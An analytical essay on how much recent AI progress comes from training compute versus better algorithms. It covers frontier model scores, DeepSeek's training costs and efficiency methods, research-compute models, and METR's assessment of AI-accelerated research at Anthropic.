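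The shape of the change is a better clue, because a single invention that developers adopted and never improved would raise the line without making it steeper. Continued growth at 14 points a year suggests that developers kept adding something, whether compute or new ideas. The gains on maths and programming, together with the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, also point towards reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show an acceleration.

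The timing of the acceleration is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 on the ECI, five months before o1, and to October on METR's measure. If the April date were exact, something other than o1 must have started the acceleration. But there are so few record-setting models on either side of that date that it could easily have begun several months later.

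### Larger training runs in 2026

OpenAI returned to large-scale pre-training with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Lü Qian (吕倩) reports for the Chinese outlet Yicai that it is OpenAI's largest training project so far (*超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). The company pre-trained it on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. According to the LifeArchitect web page *GPT 6*, OpenAI's chief executive said on 12 March that the company was training its next model at the Texas site.

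OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but it can be roughly estimated from the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three to five months. The length of the run is a guess, and lower utilisation could bring the total below Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶.

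GPT-6 Astra's pre-training would then be 1.4 to 11 times as large as GPT-4.5's, going by the hardware estimates. It would be only about two or three times Grok 4's total training compute, but fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra may have reached that level if OpenAI also used a lot of reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the company knows.

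The larger run did not produce an obvious jump in the ECI. Epoch AI gave Astra a score of 166, compared with about 165 on the reasoning trend for its release date. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. If each doubling of training compute adds 2.8 points, a 2.7-fold increase could account for the whole four-point difference between the two models, but so could eight weeks of unusually good research.

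More pre-training may also have reduced how much thinking Astra needs, and the ECI would not measure that reduction. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes. Lü also reports that Astra completes many tasks with less written reasoning.

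However, OpenAI changed other things at the same time. It credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped". A looped model passes each token through some of the same layers more than once, so it can do more calculation without writing more tokens. Looping is both a new design and a new way to use compute, and it would make the 6ND rule undercount the model's training compute.

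Anthropic's models are even harder to assess. Its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was such an advance that Anthropic restricted it to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it made about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates put it close to the trend on Epoch AI's version.

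Todd thinks the two most plausible explanations are an unusually large increase in training compute and chance. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times larger. If so, training it would take five times as much compute with the same amount of text, or 25 times as much if the text also increased fivefold. But a company can raise prices when chips are scarce, so the price is weak evidence of size. One outside guess, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, is that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP.

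Todd doubts that AI assistance sped up Anthropic's research enough to explain the jump, though the website Globaia reports that METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

Claude Fable, the more widely available sister line to Mythos, offers a better comparison because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.8 a score of 157.7 and Fable 5 a score of 162.5. Anthropic probably used similar methods for both, so scale is a natural explanation for the gap. About 3.3 times as much training compute would be enough to produce it. But the two scores' margins of error overlap slightly, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored within a point of Fable 5. If Opus 5 was a smaller model, better methods or distillation had made up for most of the difference in about six weeks.

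No public estimate of the training compute behind Google's Gemini 4 appears to exist, so the model cannot show whether larger training runs brought larger gains. ECI comparisons with later models will also need care, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change in the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026.

### The best case for algorithms and for compute

Small models provide the most striking evidence for the role of algorithms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has an ECI score of 136.8, less than a point below GPT-4.5's. OpenAI released it five months after GPT-4.5 and trained it with 400 to 1,900 times less compute, based on hardware estimates for GPT-4.5. Longer answers and possible help from larger models may explain part of this result, but growth in training compute can't. Reasoning methods also spread quickly. DeepSeek-R1 came within three points of o1 about a month after o1's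 full release.

Advocates of this view can also answer the objection that reasoning merely moved the cost from training to use. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard maths benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months, even though each token had become more expensive. If longer answers were the main source of progress, the cost should not have fallen so quickly.

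*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar pattern in tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering, where the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware and competition account for some of that fall. The study also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, which is evidence that compute matters. Users often have to pay for a lot of inference compute when an ability first appears, and better methods later make it cheaper.

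On this second reading, developers learned from the reasoning breakthrough where to add compute, and the added compute produced most of the gains. Ord's comparison of the two Claude models and GPT-4.5's place on the pre-training trend both support that view. The apparent break between progress and training compute in 2025 would then be temporary, because reinforcement learning initially used so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a developer can increase that amount tenfold and raise total training compute by only about 9 per cent.

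Developers can scale up reinforcement learning at little extra cost while it uses far less compute than pretraining, but not once the two use equal amounts. xAI's chart suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would then multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased reinforcement-learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Repeating that increase would multiply the cost about a millionfold, so further progress from reinforcement learning will need either much larger training budgets or algorithms that get more from each operation.

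## DeepSeek as a test of whether algorithms can replace compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. V3 roughly matched leading American models on many tests, although DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. After R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check how much compute it used, so V3 and R1 are a useful test of the extent to which better methods can make up for a smaller training run.

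### The reported cost

The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) list the chip hours used for each stage. Both assume that an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
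| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for fine-tuning R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figures leave out earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek ran to choose the model's design and data. The $5.6 million for V3 also excludes the training of an R1-type model that DeepSeek used to write reasoning examples for V3. The R1 figures leave out trials on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

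News reports in September 2025 gave R1's cost as $294,000, which covers only the stages added to V3. CTV News, in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, compared that figure with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. A fairer comparison would use the full $5.9 million, which includes the cost of training V3.

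The reported V3 figures fit the model's design, though many people doubted them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that the chips reached only about 23 per cent of their top speed, so the reported hours are, if anything, high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula for the chip time a training run needs and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. It concludes that DeepSeek did not evade the scaling laws, but the formula predicts only chip time, not how good the model will be.

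### Where the savings came from

The largest saving in operations came from a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Most layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. For each token, the model calculates a score for every expert, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Training on a given text therefore takes about an eighteenth of the operations that a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need. The compute-equivalent gain is smaller than 18, because the dense model would perform better.

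This design is hard to train. If the model sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead made small adjustments after every training step, lowering the scores of experts that had received too many tokens and raising the scores of those that had received too few. Moving tokens between chips would also have taken about as long as the calculation itself, so DeepSeek's engineers ran the two at the same time.

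DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory. While a language model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it can refer back to them. V3 stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, this takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The method mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, though it also helps with reinforcement learning.

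Finally, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. These numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can force many others to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling the numbers in small groups and adding up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of its level with 16-bit training.

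A comparison in FLOP misses the saving from 8-bit arithmetic, along with most of the benefit of the compressed memory.

### Compute and test scores

V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, where N is the 37 billion active parameters and D is the 14.8 trillion tokens. The next table combines compute estimates with scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. Epoch AI calls its estimate for o1 speculative. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra compute, so both models have the same estimate.

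| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 75.9 | 59.1 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 4 × 10²⁵ | 72.6 | 49.9 | 38.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | not published | 78.0 | 65.0 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 84.0 | 71.5 | 30.1 |
| o1 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | not given | 75.7 | 47.0 |

V3 beat GPT-4o on the two exams with perhaps a twelfth of the compute, but did much worse on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Similarly, R1 came close to o1 on science questions but was well behind it on SimpleQA. So DeepSeek's methods saved more compute on some abilities than on others.

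Llama 3.1 405B is a firmer comparison because Meta disclosed more about its training. The model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 11.5 times as much as V3, but V3 outscored it on the main knowledge exams.

R1's low price is weaker evidence of efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

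### Ordinary progress or an unusual advance

Many people took V3 as evidence that better algorithms could replace compute. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, wrote that models this capable were supposed to need clusters of about 16,000. Sanderson and colleagues argue from V3's training time that capabilities could keep improving even if compute suddenly stopped growing.

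In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models on the scaling curve. By those estimates, V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

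Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost about a quarter to a ninth as much, which fits his argument. But the fourfold rate is a guess that seems to include savings from cheaper hardware. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The next table shows how much ordinary progress would save between each model and V3, at three yearly rates. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it uses an assumed training cost of $30 million and the seven to ten months that Amodei gives between the two training runs. For the other models, it uses compute and release dates.

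| Compared with | V3's saving | Time between models | At 3-fold a year | At 4-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5-fold | 5 months | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | about 12-fold | 7.5 months | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5-fold | 8.5 months | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. At a rate of fourfold progress a year, those five months account for 24 per cent of the gap between the two models on a log scale, compared with 57 per cent for a full year. Much of the rest of the gap probably reflects Meta's choices. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and lacks several of V3's other improvements. V3 was therefore far more efficient than Meta's model, but much closer to the trend when compared with Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimated at the time that DeepSeek was about six months behind the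 leading American companies in software efficiency.

Amodei's argument is consistent with the idea that algorithms can replace compute. If costs fall fourfold a year, better methods are replacing a great deal of compute every year, at DeepSeek and everywhere else. He disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done something exceptional and the conclusion that companies would need fewer chips. He expected American companies to adopt the same methods and keep spending as much or more, because a better model is worth so much to them.

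Mertens and colleagues credit DeepSeek with even less. They estimate that it is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. But their figure for V3's compute is 18 times too high, which hides the main saving from V3's mixture-of-experts design. If every DeepSeek model in their data had the same error and small developers' models had none, DeepSeek's corrected factor would be about 42. The true correction is probably smaller, because some of DeepSeek's older models were dense. The measure also averages over all of a company's models and leaves out savings in chip time.

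### Learning from stronger models

Another explanation is distillation. If V3 and R1 learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, they are weaker evidence for better algorithms.

DeepSeek acknowledges a mild form of this. It trained V3's base version on web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company denies deliberately adding such text in the last part of pre-training. Any developer that collected web pages in 2024 would have picked up similar text, so this material can't explain much of V3's advantage over other models of that year.

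For R1, the dispute was about whether it had copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees it had not. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that reinforcement learning alone was probably enough.

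A smaller model can come close to R1's scores with little extra compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME maths competition, against R1's 79.8, and 62.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 71.5. By the 6ND rule, its fine-tuning took only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of R1's total. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, so a model's size limits how much it can gain this way.

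In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. A threefold reduction, combined with five months of algorithmic progress at a fourfold yearly rate, would account for about 70 per cent of the gap in training compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on a log scale. There is little evidence that V3 gained that much from other models' outputs. Such training may better explain the performance of later models, since Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs.

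### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek also had more hardware than the cost of one run suggests. Amodei cites a report, which he could not confirm, that the company had 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H100, worth about $1 billion. He guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If all 50,000 ran for a year, they would provide 438 million chip-hours, and V3's final run would account for 0.6 per cent of them.

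DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought the company still needed compute despite its better algorithms. Sanderson and colleagues quote him as saying that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If DeepSeek could easily have replaced compute with better methods, the bans would have been less of a problem.

DeepSeek has since obtained more money and chips. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* (2026) reports that the company's second funding round had raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion. In November 2026 the financial news site 鉅亨網 reported research by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found numerical traces matching Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies.

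### Keeping pace in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. DeepSeek says the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. V4-Pro almost certainly used far less compute than the largest American runs. To match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4 through pre-training alone, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 1.7 quadrillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as it used for V3.

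DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4-Pro slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimates that it trails the frontier by three to six months. On agent tests, V4-Pro was level with other leading open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and slightly behind the best closed ones. Its clearest advance was in efficiency. NVIDIA reports that V4's new attention design cuts the operations needed per token by 73 per cent and the attention memory by 90 per cent, compared with DeepSeek's previous model.

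In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that it beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. Those American models were about two months old, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that an October update brought better scores with shorter outputs.

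Outside estimates of the lag are similar. In November the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who also runs a Chinese AI company, put Anthropic's lead over Chinese open models at six months, 鉅亨網 reports. In April Epoch AI had found a roughly constant lag for both Chinese and open models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have therefore improved about as fast as the frontier while remaining behind it.

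A lag in months implies a gap in effective compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows between 15-fold and 50-fold a year, a developer three to six months behind has between a half and a seventh of the frontier's effective compute. If that developer used a tenth of the frontier's training compute, better methods or help from stronger models must have made each unit of its compute 1.4 to 5 times as effective as the frontier's. That would offset only part of the tenfold disadvantage.

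Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can close the rest of the gap. They can invent better methods, copy other companies' methods or train on stronger models' outputs, but only invention could put them ahead. Larger companies also have talented researchers and can copy DeepSeek's published methods. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed constant because the gap in total compute has not changed much. It thinks the compute gap could widen as American companies finish much larger data centres, though smuggled or rented chips would work against this.

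### When a small gap matters

Whether a developer with less compute seems to be catching up also depends on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare two developers who both benefit from better algorithms and chips, although only one keeps increasing its spending. If P is performance as a function of effective compute, C₀ is the starting level and t is time, the gap between them is

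P(bᵗ·C₀) − P(aᵗ·C₀), with b > a > 1

They call a measure "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), provided its growth is reasonably regular. Benchmark scores have an upper limit, so they are meek. The length of task an agent can complete is mighty, since it seems to rise as a power of compute.

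Two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose one developer always has ten times the effective compute of its rival, and each tenfold increase adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a right answer. The leader scores 69 per cent when the rival scores 50, and 97.7 per cent when the rival reaches 95. The gap has shrunk from 19 points to less than three, but the rival now makes more than twice as many errors as the leader, up from 1.6 times as many, so the leader's advantage has not shrunk for someone who needs long tasks completed without a mistake.

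These are long-run results. Fogelson and colleagues note that even on a meek measure the gap widens at first, so the frontier could extend its lead for years before others catch up. The argument also assumes that useful methods eventually reach everyone. If they do, chip restrictions would only delay a rival's progress on meek measures but could hold it back indefinitely on mighty ones.

### Below the frontier and at it

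Below the frontier, V3 is strong evidence that better methods can replace a lot of compute. It outscored a model trained with 11.5 times as much, and errors in the reported figures could not explain so large a gap. But V3 attracted attention because it was unusually efficient, so it is a poor guide to what a typical developer could achieve with the same chips. Its main saving, which came from its mixture-of-experts design, may also depend on scale, since Sanderson and colleagues classify that method as compute-dependent. V3's final training run used ten times as much compute as GPT-3's, and a developer with much less compute might have gained far less from the same design.

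The evidence is weaker at the frontier. R1 came closest to matching the best model available, but it arrived when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and every company was still spending little on it. R1's extra training took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would pass as companies scaled up the new kind of training. DeepSeek's estimate that V4 lags the frontier by three to six months is consistent with that prediction, but it doesn't show that a shortage of compute caused the lag.

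A developer that stayed ahead of the leaders on a broad range of tasks for several months, with a tenth of their compute, would be stronger evidence that algorithms can replace compute. DeepSeek has not done this.

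## Computing power as an input to algorithm research

Most attempts to divide AI progress between compute and algorithms leave out research compute, the computing power used for experiments. The reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 likewise left out the experiments that went into designing it. Researchers find better algorithms mainly by trying them. They train one model with a proposed change and one without it, and keep the change if it helps. AI companies often use a large part of their compute for this work, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes. Whatever researchers discover this way goes into the residual and counts as algorithmic progress. If they would have discovered less with fewer chips, part of that credit belongs to research compute.

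### A formula for research

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress is the speed at which algorithms improve. Its two inputs are research compute and labour, which includes the work of AI agents as well as people. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, while doubling only labour raises it by 46 per cent and doubling only research compute raises it by 37 per cent. To double the speed by increasing only one input, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour or 4.7 times as much research compute.

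If ideas get harder to find, research inputs have to keep growing for algorithms to improve at a steady rate. If research compute grows fourfold a year and labour twofold, compute accounts for 62 per cent of the growth in research effort on a log scale, and labour for 38 per cent. Algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 38 per cent of its old rate if research compute stopped growing, or to 62 per cent if labour stopped growing instead.

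These invented growth rates would also change the division of past progress. Measured on a log scale, training compute accounted for 58 per cent of progress in language models from 2014 to 2023, and algorithms for 42 per cent. If 62 per cent of the algorithms' share were credited to research compute, computing power for training and research together would account for 84 per cent of the total.

The exponents are uncertain. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, cites Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. If shares of spending are a good guide to the exponents, labour's exponent is below 0.55.

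### What past inventions cost

Many useful ideas needed little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the amount used to train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model across many chips, needed as much computing speed as about 50 H100 GPUs provide.

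A cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett argues from this count that only very tight limits would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so losing half of the innovations could still matter a great deal. It also leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. On the other hand, researchers would have used compute more carefully if they had had less of it, so they may have needed less than they used.

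The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year in Barnett's comparison, so cheaper chips alone do not explain the increase. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about three times GPT-3's training compute. Researchers may need larger experiments because they have already found the easier ideas, or they may run them only because they have the chips.

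### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, at a price. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in that formula. A more general version is

software progress ∝ [0.55·L^ρ + 0.45·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, R is research compute and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The next table shows how many times faster algorithms would improve if labour grew and research compute did not:

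| Elasticity of substitution | 3 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 35 |

Tripling labour has about the same effect in all three rows, so modest gains from AI assistance are little help in predicting the effect of a very large gain.

There is little evidence on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff. Researchers can look at whether companies shifted spending towards compute when it became cheaper relative to staff. But the relative price is hard to measure, because AI companies pay employees largely in shares whose value has risen enormously and get some of their compute through partnerships instead of at market prices.

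OpenAI's data on its own research are weak evidence that a lack of compute is limiting its experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose by about 900 per cent after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would a move to fewer, larger experiments.

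METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that gives a clearer picture of labour alone. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered one well-defined engineering task, so it can't show how much faster a whole research programme would go if its experiments had to wait for chips.

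### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on a whole company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR accepts access and free tokens from AI companies but not payment for its work.

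The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

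METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though its researchers would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they are confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause. They tentatively guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

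Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply the whole speed-up. If algorithms had been responsible for 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute, they would now have to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before. If they had been responsible for 59 per cent, they would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

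Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and research compute matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly guesses that the gain needed by now is tenfold.

Estimates of the actual gain vary widely. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold. Anthropic has stated that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely.

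### The case for research compute

Cotra's large figures are based on the assumption that research compute stayed on its old path, which Tadepalli doubts. In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more unit of research compute is proportional to (L/R)^0.55, where L is research labour and R is research compute. If AI triples research labour, another unit of compute becomes 1.8 times as useful. A company that can get more compute at a constant cost should therefore keep adding it until research compute has tripled too. Labour then supplies 55 per cent of the logarithmic gain and compute 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent is split in the same proportions, AI assistance accounts for 44 per cent of the speed-up, research compute for 36 per cent and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

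METR's confidence about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

The assumption of constant cost is weaker, because Anthropic has to rent or buy extra chips, or take them from training and customers. If more than a third of its compute already went to research, it could not have tripled that amount just by reallocating compute. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI would get 80 per cent of the credit if the cost of another unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In that case, a company whose research labour tripled would add only about 38 per cent more research compute.

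Anthropic's total compute spending grows about fourfold a year by You's estimate, but steady growth at that rate would not explain a sudden speed-up. Tadepalli's explanation can hold only if research compute rose above its earlier trend after October 2025, and no public figures show whether it did.

Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. Suppose Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI agents had made them easier to set up. METR's figure could then be correct as an estimate of what AI caused, because none of the 80 per cent would have happened without the agents. Tadepalli's figure could also be correct, because 36 of those points also depended on the extra research compute. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare raised the same issue about machines that firms buy because productivity has risen.

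Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out severe compute bottlenecks. The table above supports this, because with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than 2.2 times as fast, and doubling overall progress probably requires more than that. But Davidson assumes that growth in compute did not accelerate. If Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments, the speed-up is much weaker evidence that labour can replace compute.

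Davidson still thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that scale-dependent algorithms could make progress slower if training runs stopped growing.

### The case for reinforcement learning

Another reply attributes the speed-up to a change in training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, responds to METR's report by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not mean that the frontier is moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Few people attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

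Anthropic released its first model with extended thinking in February 2025, well before its models' scores began to rise faster, so reinforcement learning can explain the faster rise only if Anthropic later increased the scale or quality of this training. Anthropic could have done so while total training compute grew at its old rate, if reinforcement learning was still a small part of that total. But according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on the training compute used in each area. METR may have had good reasons, which it could not publish, to reject this explanation.

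The two accounts are also partly compatible. Reinforcement learning could have started the speed-up in late 2025, when METR itself thinks other factors were important, and AI assistance could have sustained it in 2026.

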